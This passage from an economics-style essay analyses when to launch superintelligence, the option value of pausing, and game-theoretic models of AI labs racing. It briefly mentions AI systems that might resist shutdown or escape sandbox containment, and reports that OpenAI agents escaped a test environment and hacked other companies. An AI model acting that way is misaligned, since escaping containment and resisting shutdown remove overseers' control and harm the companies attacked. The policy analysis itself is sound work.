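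Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but sees it as one voice in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which several moral theories share the vote. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. The commenter accepted this but answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

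That answer is convincing. Bostrom's reply is a good reason to study the person-affecting view, but it doesn't justify basing the launch date on that view. He sometimes blurs this difference, for example when he calls surgery the appropriate comparison without adding that it is appropriate only if future people don't count.

Another critic noticed that Bostrom's first calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. It would therefore also favor killing 97% of the world's population so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that such a lottery would leave people with extremely unequal lives. Both points are fair, but neither explains why extinction should count as no worse than a disaster with survivors who could rebuild. Jones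 acknowledges that his own model has the same feature, and that many people would instinctively be more cautious.

### People's wish that humanity continue

Even someone who counts only existing people has to consider what those people want. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected that many people want their children to do well and the world not to end, and that Bostrom's measure of years and quality of life leaves out these wishes. Bostrom agreed that people have them, but thought the wish for humanity to survive belonged in the impersonal analysis he had postponed.

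Leaving concern for future generations out of Bostrom's model makes the best wait much shorter. One commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a risk of catastrophe that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

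It is hard to know how strong this wish is. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, didn't rate extinction as uniquely bad. But having fewer children doesn't show that people are indifferent to whether anyone has children at all. The rerun also requires only a modest sacrifice from people who expect to live for more than a thousand years.

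### Consent to the gamble

A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody has asked eight billion people whether they want to take this risk. Kulveit objected that the comparison leaves the decision to a planner instead of the patient. Bostrom answered that studying the likely consequences of a choice doesn't require settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the risks before a patient decides. He also expected the real decision to come from a process that was neither ideal nor fully legitimate, and thought the useful question then was how people could improve it.

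This defends the analysis, but it doesn't answer the objection to an actual launch. Bostrom himself says that a launch date that suits a dying person may be far too early for a healthy young one. Unlike a patient who chooses a dangerous operation, a developer who launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who would rather wait or who never wanted to live for centuries.

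### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom accepts that the argument for hurrying is weaker if medicine can extend lives without superintelligence. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a very safe launch. In the earlier scenario with 50% risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls to 0.07% as soon as the system is ready.

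One commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity research is, although he gives detailed figures for safety progress. Bostrom replied that longevity research had been slow so far. He also thought that cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, faced serious social obstacles even if it worked. He saw some hope that AI short of superintelligence could speed up longevity research, and took this as another reason to pause late, when the available AI would be most useful.

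If that hope is right, fewer people would also die because of a pause. A company can stop building more capable models and still let scientists use its existing ones to look for new drugs. The only lives lost by waiting for superintelligence would be those it would save and existing AI could not. If drugs found with existing AI cut the death rate by a third, the threshold for waiting another year at 20% risk would fall from 0.6 points to 0.4.

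## Which mistakes can be undone

A company that wastes $200 billion on data centers can earn the money back, and a government that pauses AI for too long can end the pause, but nobody can reverse human extinction. One of the main objections to the asymmetry argument is that it compares the sizes of two losses but leaves out whether either is permanent.

Whether a mistake can be undone affects when to act, as well as how much is lost. People can use what they learn from a mistake to choose again only if it is reversible.

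### The value of waiting to learn

Economists first worked out the value of keeping a choice open for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Fisher gives the simplest version in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A government must choose between developing a piece of land and preserving it. It can't undo development, but if it preserves the land, it can still develop it later, when it knows more about what each use is worth.

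An ordinary cost-benefit calculation replaces the uncertain future benefits with their averages and picks the better use. That undervalues preservation, because a government that waits can choose after it learns the facts. The amount by which the calculation undervalues preservation is the option value, and it doesn't depend on the government being risk-averse.

Twenty years later, *Investment under Uncertainty*, by Dixit and Pindyck, applied similar reasoning to companies. A factory can be profitable on average and still be worth putting off for a year if the company can't recover the cost of building it and will soon know whether prices are going up or down. Meta's policy of preparing sites before it buys the chips follows the same logic.

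Now suppose that launching a superintelligence has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 500. Waiting costs 5.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 90% × 100 − 10% × 500 | 40 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then launch | 40 − 5 | 35 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, launch only if it is safe | 90% × 100 − 5 | 85 |

If the only alternative to launching now were never launching, launching would be right. Waiting is more than twice as good as launching now if the developer learns which case holds, and slightly worse if it learns nothing. The case for delay therefore depends on what people learn during it. The OECD makes the same point about cost-benefit analysis in general, where waiting has this kind of option value only if there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more.

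Economists measure the option value in two ways, and Traeger (2013) explains how they differ in *What's the Option?*. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, here 85 − 35 = 50. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net gain from being able to wait at all, here 85 − 40 = 45.

Waiting can be better than launching now even if the tests are imperfect. If they catch a share c of dangerous launches and never stop a safe one, waiting is worth 35 + 50c, which is better than launching now when c is above 10%. False alarms are more of a problem. Tests that catch half of the dangerous launches are worse than no tests if they also permanently stop more than about 22% of the safe ones.

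A worse catastrophe strengthens the case for waiting. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 500, launching now would lose 10 on average, while waiting and learning would still be worth 85, because the dangerous launch would never happen.

Being able to undo a launch has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer could shut down a dangerous system after losing only 20. Launching now would then be worth 88, slightly more than waiting for perfect information. Companies release ordinary software in roughly this way, fixing faults as users find them. The argument for waiting is much stronger for a system that might resist being shut down.

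### Adopting a dangerous technology gradually

The example has a single launch, but people can also adopt a technology one industry at a time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), two economists at MIT, model this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a 20% chance of turning out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology can't switch back. The damage in each industry is between one and five times its output, and it grows as the technology improves.

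Each year without a disaster is a little evidence that none is coming. On these assumptions, the probability of a disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the industries where the damage would be smallest, and to speed up as the risk falls.

If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the whole economy should take about 40 years to switch to it, and almost 60 if the advantage is 1.8 points. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a larger advantage calls for a slower switch. A faster-improving technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them.

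By their formula, when the technology improves faster, the first industries should switch sooner, after about nine years instead of 18, but riskier industries should wait longer. If the possible damage is smaller than the benefits, faster improvement is a reason for wider adoption.

Private companies will adopt the technology too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes set for each industry, or a ban on its use in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

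Their 40- and 60-year figures are a poor guide to superintelligence. The model assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting sacrifices nothing at first. If the technology started out 50% better, about an eighth of industries would adopt the slower-improving version immediately under the same formula. The model also requires growth to stay below its 4% annual discount rate, so it can't cover the 10% growth that Jones considered. But it understates the case for waiting too, because its worst disaster does some industries damage worth five times their output, which is far less than the damage from extinction.

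### Learning in the laboratory or from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much depends on this assumption. In his model, society chooses how widely to use AI now and chooses again later, and wider use makes it more likely to discover a hidden harm. If AI is harmful and society uses it in 30% of the possible places, society has a 30% chance of finding out.

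For example, suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but does damage of 5 in each period if AI turns out to be harmful. Leaving out discounting, Gans's model gives these levels of first-period use:

| Chance that AI is harmful | No chance to learn | Learning from use, adoption irreversible | Learning from use, adoption reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | everywhere | everywhere | everywhere |
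| 15% | everywhere | 71% | everywhere |
| 22% | nowhere | 44% | everywhere |
| 30% | nowhere | nowhere | everywhere |

When society can withdraw AI, it has reason to adopt it quickly and learn whether it is harmful. Even at a 30% risk of harm, it should use AI everywhere, because the chance to learn whether to continue outweighs the loss it expects in the first period. When society can't withdraw AI, a fairly optimistic society should hold back and a fairly pessimistic one should try a little. If researchers could discover the harm in a laboratory, nobody would need to adopt AI to learn about it, and irreversibility would be a reason to wait.

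The realistic way to learn about a harm depends on the harm. Gans is mostly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. A laboratory test can't easily show how millions of people will respond to a new social media algorithm, so real use is often the best test. But if a superintelligence escapes human control, the first clear sign of danger may be the catastrophe itself. People can still learn from the failures of weaker models, such as recent cases where AI models hacked other companies, as long as stronger models fail in similar ways.

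Testing with a limited group of users is a compromise. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator decide whether a developer may release a system immediately or must first test it in a "sandbox". After the test, the regulator either allows a public release or requires the developer to withdraw the system. Taxing developers for the expected harm doesn't work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them believes. The proposal applies the reasoning in the option-value example to regulation. Sandbox testing works only if the sandbox can contain the system, which is hard to guarantee when the system is more capable than its testers.

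### How much safety a month of research buys

All these results depend on how quickly people learn, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this. Gan models the period between AI that can do all of a company's programming and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed.

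A laboratory divides its compute between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Stronger models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge lowers the danger of every later model. The regulator promises to cap the risk of catastrophe in any month. It also promises that no milestone will arrive more than a year late, since a rival would need about a year to catch up. That year is at the low end of the one or two years that Amodei thinks pacing could gain.

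Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, which estimates a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. In his central case, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of the danger from all later models.

To meet the ceiling, the laboratory has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of its compute on safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra year. It can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as in the central case.

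A plan that does work needs 69% productivity. The laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research, then develops its models at the original speed and puts all its spare compute into more safety research. Compute quadruples during the first year, so development then needs an eighth of it instead of half. At 69% productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, but customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of what they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure of the central case, seven and a half months of safety research at the start would be enough to leave the same 8% chance, and customers would lose only 4.1%.

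Better evidence about safety research is therefore valuable in itself, because it lets a regulator choose a shorter and cheaper delay.

If safety research continues at its usual level, pausing lowers the risk only in the first 15.9 months. After that, the current model is so dangerous that keeping it running adds more risk than the research removes. The cutoff is month 16.7 if the pause moves research compute into safety work, and month 14.8 if it gives all the compute to customers.

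Slowing down can make catastrophe more likely if safety research achieves nothing. In one of Gan's examples, a rule limits research on stronger models to 7.7% of compute and extends the 18 months to 30. If safety research is unproductive, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer running dangerous models on the way.

Many people would call the 75% figure too high, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. When he reruns the model with lower risks, the productivity requirements stay the same, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. A more important assumption is that what researchers learn from weaker models still works on stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models got stronger, the learn-first plan would need safety research to be more productive than in the central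 case.

### When waiting goes wrong

Waiting also does permanent harm. Ending a pause can't fully undo that harm, because a cure that arrives afterward comes too late for everyone who died in the meantime. These deaths belong in the cost of waiting, which the launch example set at 5. With perfect learning, waiting would still be better at any cost below 50. Although it doesn't help the people who die during the wait, a delay also leaves the survivors free to launch later, whereas extinction leaves nobody to choose.

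A badly designed pause can do more harm than the delay alone. Bostrom worries that a pause could become permanent, or that compute stored up during it could drive a sudden jump afterwards. The launch example can show how much these two worries matter. Launching now is worth 40, and the table gives the value of waiting.

| What happens after the decision to wait | Tests catch every dangerous launch | Tests catch half |
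|---|---|---|
| No complications | 85 | 60 |
| One chance in three that the pause never ends | 55 | 38 |
| Stored-up compute doubles the risk to 20% | 75 | 25 |

Waiting is still better than launching now under either complication if the tests are perfect, but either one makes waiting worse if the tests catch only half of the dangerous launches. Waiting is most valuable when a launch would be hard to undo and research is likely to reveal the danger in time. It is wasteful when nobody is doing that research, or when the developer will launch on the same date whatever the research finds.

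This makes it hard to choose an end date. A fixed date stops a pause from becoming permanent, but the pause loses most of its option value if it has to end on schedule even when researchers have found a serious danger. A pause that expires unless regulators renew it on the basis of new evidence would keep more of that value, though they might renew it out of habit.

Stored-up compute is harder to deal with, because chips keep getting better and cheaper while developers wait. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that more organizations could then afford to build superintelligence. Some of them would be too poor to employ a safety team and too small for inspectors to notice. Slowing hardware progress as well would help, but chipmakers have strong reasons to resist.

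Gan's model gives a more hopeful result for an early pause. If a laboratory stops for the first 12 months and learns nothing, the chance of catastrophe still falls by 4.7 percentage points. The laboratory restarts with more compute and gets through the most dangerous stages faster, so it spends less time running dangerous models. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. But Gan assumes that an advance is no more dangerous when it happens quickly, and people who worry about a sudden jump doubt this.

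Other dangers also continue during a pause, and an aligned superintelligence (one that shares human goals) might prevent them. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and other existing dangers at about 0.003%, roughly 300 times smaller than the reduction from a year of safety research.

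Future technologies are a bigger worry. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other new technologies add up to about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese takes this as a possible reason to build superintelligence sooner. But 8% over a century averages 0.08 percentage points a year, so a year's delay for research that cut AI risk by one point would still be well worth it. A one-point cut is also more than the 0.38 points needed to justify a year's wait on behalf of people alive today, if the risk is 50%.

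These comparisons depend on McAleese's guess of one point a year, and the first years of research may achieve more than later ones. The comparisons would also change if a technology that could kill billions were about to become widely available, because the danger would be concentrated in the next few years. McAleese concludes that a delay of hundreds of years would probably be unwise, because research would eventually remove less risk each year than other new technologies added.

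## Why companies may race even when all of them lose by it

A delay that would be good for humanity can still be bad for the company that makes it. If a company waits and its rivals don't, it alone bears the losses from being late, while everyone shares the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe. If it hurries, it keeps the gains from being early and bears only a small part of the extra danger.

### A company's share of the danger

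A rough calculation shows how small that part can be. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. For 340 million Americans, a 1% chance of extinction is therefore equivalent to a loss of about $34 trillion.

For a company worth $1 trillion with 10,000 employees, the same 1% chance costs the owners $10 billion in expected share value and the employees $1 billion, if their lives are given the usual value. A company that counted both in full would still count only about 0.03% of the loss to Americans, and none of the loss to anyone else.

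When a company ignores the harm its decisions may do to other people, economists call that harm an externality. Governments can often make a polluter pay for such harm, but no court could collect damages after human extinction. Even after a smaller disaster, a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

This calculation is a little unfair to the people who run AI companies, because they and their families would also die in a catastrophe. Some of them may value their own lives at far more than $10 million. But they can still have a reason to race even if they dread a catastrophe.

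### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs are competing for a prize worth 100. If both race or both hold back, they split the prize, and if only one races, that lab takes all of it. Each lab that races adds ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, in which each lab would lose 300.

If only one lab races, it wins 100 but has a 10% chance of losing 300, so on average it gains 70. The other lab wins nothing and has the same chance of losing 300, so it averages −30. If both race, each wins 50 but has a 20% chance of losing 300, so each averages −10.

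| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | 50 each | A gets −30, B gets 70 |
| Lab A races | A gets 70, B gets −30 | −10 each |

Lab A does better by racing, whatever Lab B does. If B holds back, racing gives A 70 instead of 50, and if B races, racing gives A −10 instead of −30. The same is true for B. So both race and each ends up with −10, when each could have had 50 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

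A lab that races always gains another 50 of the prize and loses 30 because racing adds ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The other lab loses 80, which the racer ignores. A lab will stop racing only if it counts a catastrophe as a loss of more than 500, because only then do the ten points of risk outweigh the 50 it gains. Below that value both labs race. They gain nothing from it as a pair, because the prize is 100 however they divide it.

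The threshold of 500 depends on how much danger each racer adds. If each added only five points, the threshold would be 1,000. A lab that thinks its own work adds little danger may therefore race even if it thinks a catastrophe would be terrible.

Many people in the industry describe their position this way. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow AI development. It said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

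### Cutting corners to finish first

Real labs can also race by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) gives the best-known model of this choice. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

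The result depends on enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' term for how much a team minds losing to another team. At full enmity, losing is as bad as a disaster, and at half enmity it is halfway between winning and a disaster. The table uses their formulas to give the chance of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 1.5, which makes capability matter somewhat more than cutting corners.

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
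|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Two teams, full enmity | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely and, in most cases, so does having more teams. More surprisingly, knowing their own or each other's capabilities also raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and so has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. AI companies are often in a similar position, since independent testers publish scores that show how close their rivals are.

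The model's weakest assumption is that every team has to keep building. A team can take more care, but it can't stop, and it can't respond if another team becomes more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. The model therefore can't show whether teams would take more care if a disaster were much worse.

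*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though building the AI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why in an article by the authors' policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

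Giving each firm more resources always makes the AI arrive sooner. It also makes the AI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on precautions, but more dangerous when there are many. Limiting every firm's compute could therefore make the AI less safe in an industry with only a few firms.

This result depends on speed and safety competing for the same limited resources. That is a fair assumption for compute, which companies have to order years ahead, but some safety work also makes a product better. For example, customers want an AI that follows instructions. When safety work helps sales, a company has less reason to cut corners on it than this result implies.

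Economists disagree about whether extra competitors make a race more reckless. In *Competitively Irresponsible*, Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes them less reckless. In his model, all competitors end up taking the same amount of risk, and the most reckless one determines how much. A year later, he and two co-authors found that extra competitors make a race more reckless.

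In a larger version of the two-lab game, each extra competitor adds danger but also leaves less of the prize for other labs considering the race. If three labs race, each expects a third of the prize, or 33, which is still more than the 30 that racing costs it. The chance of catastrophe rises from 20% to 30%, and each lab ends up with −57. A fourth lab would get only 25 by joining, less than the cost of racing, so it stays out.

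### Whether a greater danger stops the race

In the two-lab game, both labs hold back if the catastrophe would be bad enough. That result depends on each lab that races adding ten percentage points of risk. Suppose instead that all the danger comes from the most advanced AI, so the chance of catastrophe is 20% whether one lab races or both do.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | 50 each | A gets −60, B gets 40 |
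| Lab A races | A gets 40, B gets −60 | −10 each |

Each lab now does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back, the lab gets 50 by holding back and 40 by racing. If the rival races, the lab gets −10 by racing and −60 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and will chase rabbits if they don't trust one another.

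A larger loss from catastrophe gives a lab more reason to hold back only if its rival is holding back. Whether the loss is 300 or 3 million, if the rival is racing, the chance of catastrophe is 20% whatever the lab does, and racing still wins the lab half the prize.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, an analysis that first appeared in December 2025, concentrates on the case where the rival is racing. Suppose a company can release an AI worth V after investing I. The AI has a probability π of being safe, and a catastrophe costs each company D. If the first company to release takes the whole prize, the two payoffs are

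first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

The expected cost of catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I.

If the AI has an 80% chance of being safe and costs 10 to build, a company will release it once it is worth 12.5. But if a catastrophe costs 300, the company can expect to gain from the release only when the AI is worth more than 87.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", because companies in it release an AI even though they expect to lose by doing so. If a catastrophe costs 3,000, companies still release the AI once it is worth 12.5, but they can expect to gain only when it is worth more than 762.5.

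Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first has a good chance of avoiding war, so fear of war is a reason to wait. In Tan's race, a company that waits faces the same danger from its rival's AI.

This reasoning is correct if the rival is certain to go ahead. But if the AI is worth 50, a company gets −30 by going first, −60 by going second, and 0 if nobody releases anything, so a company that expected its rival to wait would wait too. Tan acknowledges that the model starts with the race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration for granted. Taking that for granted is the model's weakest assumption, because a company mainly needs to know whether its rival would go ahead.

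The model's result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the second company gets half the prize, a company gains nothing by going first, and the suicide region disappears. No AI company has kept a clear lead for long, so it is hard to assume that the winner would take nearly everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, likewise argue that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would gain.

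Tan suggests penalizing the company that releases an unsafe AI. Because only the first company pays, the penalty doesn't cancel out of the comparison. With the numbers above, a penalty of 300 would raise the release point from 12.5 to 87.5, and one of 600 would raise it to 162.5, where the two companies together break even. The company would have to deposit the money in advance and would lose it if it released the AI without an independent safety certificate. Tan accepts that no company could deposit enough to cover a global catastrophe. Even 600 would cover only the harm to the two companies, not the harm to everyone else.

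Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster wouldn't slow the race unless it led to penalties or to sharing the prize. This prediction was partly tested in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios reported that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. So one company stopped without waiting for its rivals, although pausing to deal with a security breach is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a race.

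### How bad a catastrophe has to be

An online essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, starts from the opposite case. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens and both get zero. A company that could count on its rival to hold back should then build only if the expected gain from winning is greater than the expected loss from catastrophe. The race becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe is above

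W / (W + D),

where W is the value of winning and D is the cost of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. It doesn't matter how bad it would be to lose the race, because a company can't lose to a rival that isn't building.

One commenter objected that the people in charge could gain as much from winning as they would lose in a catastrophe, since they might live for a very long time instead of dying of old age. Racing would then be worthwhile for them unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded 50%, and few AI leaders put it that high.

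*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers both a rival that races and one that pauses. Its players are states, but the same algebra applies to companies. Each player either races, with a 15% risk of losing control of the AI if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe, which lowers its chance of winning. The table shows how large the loss from a catastrophe must be for pausing to become the better choice for evenly matched rivals, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.

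| | Better to pause if the rival pauses | Better to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, luck matters little | above 1.6 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, luck matters more | above 0.8 | above 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30% of the prize, luck matters little | above 0.8 | above 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four "strategic worlds". In the top row, the players are in Preemption if the loss from a catastrophe is below 1.6, and both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever it expects the other to do.

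The fourth world, Subversion, arises when one player is well ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice, and a catastrophe means a loss of 2. The leader will pause even if the other player races, because it will probably win anyway. The leader's pause gives the laggard a reason to race, since racing then raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

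A greater danger deters racing in this model because a player that pauses can still win. Against an evenly matched racer, it wins 18% of the time, and when it does, its AI is safe. Pausing therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. This small reduction is worthwhile if the catastrophe is bad enough.

The weakest assumption is that a pause removes all the danger even though one of the players still ends up with superintelligence. If careful development left a 10% risk, and racing gave the same speed advantage, the first threshold in the top row would rise from 1.6 to about 6. A company that fears catastrophe has much less reason to pause if it doubts that pausing would make its AI safe.

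### When companies can see each other stop

These models mostly treat racing as a single decision, but companies can watch each other for years and change their minds. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did. That would fit a stag hunt, but the two executives' answers would also fit a prisoner's dilemma, where both players prefer a joint pause to a joint race.

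In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies keep improving their AI until they choose to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced company's AI and comes from developing AI, not from using it. Once both companies have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

Each company weighs the risk of losing all its future profits against the profit it would gain by moving ahead of a rival that stood still. Once the risk outweighs the gain, a company can stop without fear of losing the race, because its rival will see it stop, have no reason to go on alone, and stop too. A greater danger makes the race end sooner.

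The companies can still stop far too late. In one of the paper's examples, if its units of time are years, a company that progresses while its rival stands still sees its profits grow at a rate of 80% a year. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 20% a year and grows by about half each year. The companies race for up to three and a half years, by which time there is a 78% chance that disaster has struck. If the risk starts at 40% a year instead, they stop within about 1.7 years, and the chance of disaster by then is 63%. If the risk starts at 20% but racing doesn't win either company a larger share of the market, they stop after one year, with a 22% chance of disaster.

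The companies also need to be able to see each other stop. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both may race until there is a disaster, because neither expects the other to stop in time if it stops first.

Whether companies keep racing also depends on how much each trusts the other to be rational. Fudenberg and Koh consider a company that isn't sure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. In an example with a very high risk of disaster, news of a stop takes two years to arrive on average. If each company thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational, both always race until disaster. If each puts the chance at 50%, there is at most a 4% chance that two rational companies will race until disaster. Faster news can make things worse at some levels of trust, because a company then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

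The model's weakest assumption is that stopping ends the danger. A dangerous AI system still exists after its developer stops improving it. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the risk continues, companies respond to how fast it is growing instead of how high it is. Suppose a company discounts future profits by 10% a year, and each year of progress permanently adds two percentage points to the yearly risk of disaster. If that risk is already 5%, another year of progress costs the company about 13% of its remaining value (2 / (10 + 5)). If the risk is already 30%, it costs only 5%. A company that would gain 10% in profit from another year of progress should therefore stop when the risk is 5% but continue when it is 30%, because it then has less left to lose.

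In these models, fear of catastrophe holds a company back only if its own choice changes the chance of a catastrophe. In the original two-lab game, a lab that holds back while its rival keeps racing lowers the risk by ten percentage points. In Roussel and colleagues' model the reduction is about three points, and in Tan's it is zero, so no catastrophe is bad enough to deter anyone in Tan's model. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, stopping can remove all the remaining risk, because the rival soon stops as well.

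### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

An incentive to race explains what a company does but doesn't justify it. A common justification is that a less careful rival would otherwise build the same thing. Tan cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Tan also cites Elon Musk, who started xAI in response to competitors he considered misaligned.

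The argument for racing can be right for a single lab. Suppose a rival working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful lab would have a 10% chance, and if it joined the race, it would be equally likely to win or lose. Joining would then lower the average risk from 20% to 15%.

But joining also turns one company's project into a race, and both labs may start to cut corners. If that adds more than five points of risk, the careful lab has made things worse by taking part. Joining helps only if

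risk added by competition < chance of winning × difference in risk between the labs.

A lab with only a 25% chance of winning can justify adding no more than 2.5 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Competition could easily add more than that. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lone team has no reason to cut corners and causes no disasters. In the example above, adding a second team at full enmity raises the chance of disaster to between 25% and 52%.

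A careful lab's victory also makes the world safer only if the lab stays careful, and precautions take time and compute, so the more of them it takes, the less likely it is to win. It could do some good without winning, by publishing safety methods that its rivals adopt or by showing regulators what is possible. Similarly, UChicago Harris reports that a government-backed project that puts safety ahead of speed could make private competitors more cautious. These benefits are a better reason to enter the field and move slowly than to race.

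Finally, the argument requires that the rival would probably build the AI anyway, and about as soon. Recent history gives this some support, since companies have usually caught up with the leader within months. So if one leading lab withdrew, that would probably delay the frontier by only months. But even a few months could be valuable. At the rate in Gan's central case, four extra months of safety research would remove about 29% of the danger.

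The argument becomes dangerous when every lab uses it. Suppose each of two labs believes its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. In Tan's model, if a catastrophe counts as a loss of 300, each lab sees an extra benefit of 30 from going first, because it thinks it is reducing the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. That is more than the 10 it costs to build the AI, so each lab would rather release an AI worth nothing than let its rival go first.

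Both labs now hurry because they fear catastrophe. If the catastrophe means a loss of 3,000, the extra benefit of going first is 300. The labs most eager to race will be those that fear catastrophe most and trust their own precautions most.

If five labs each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong, and a lab can't tell from its own confidence whether it is one of them. Independent comparisons of their precautions would help, and a lab that sincerely believes it should race because it is safer should welcome them. It should also want rules that bind its rivals, since it says their carelessness is why it has to race.

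## Whether losing to a rival country would be worse

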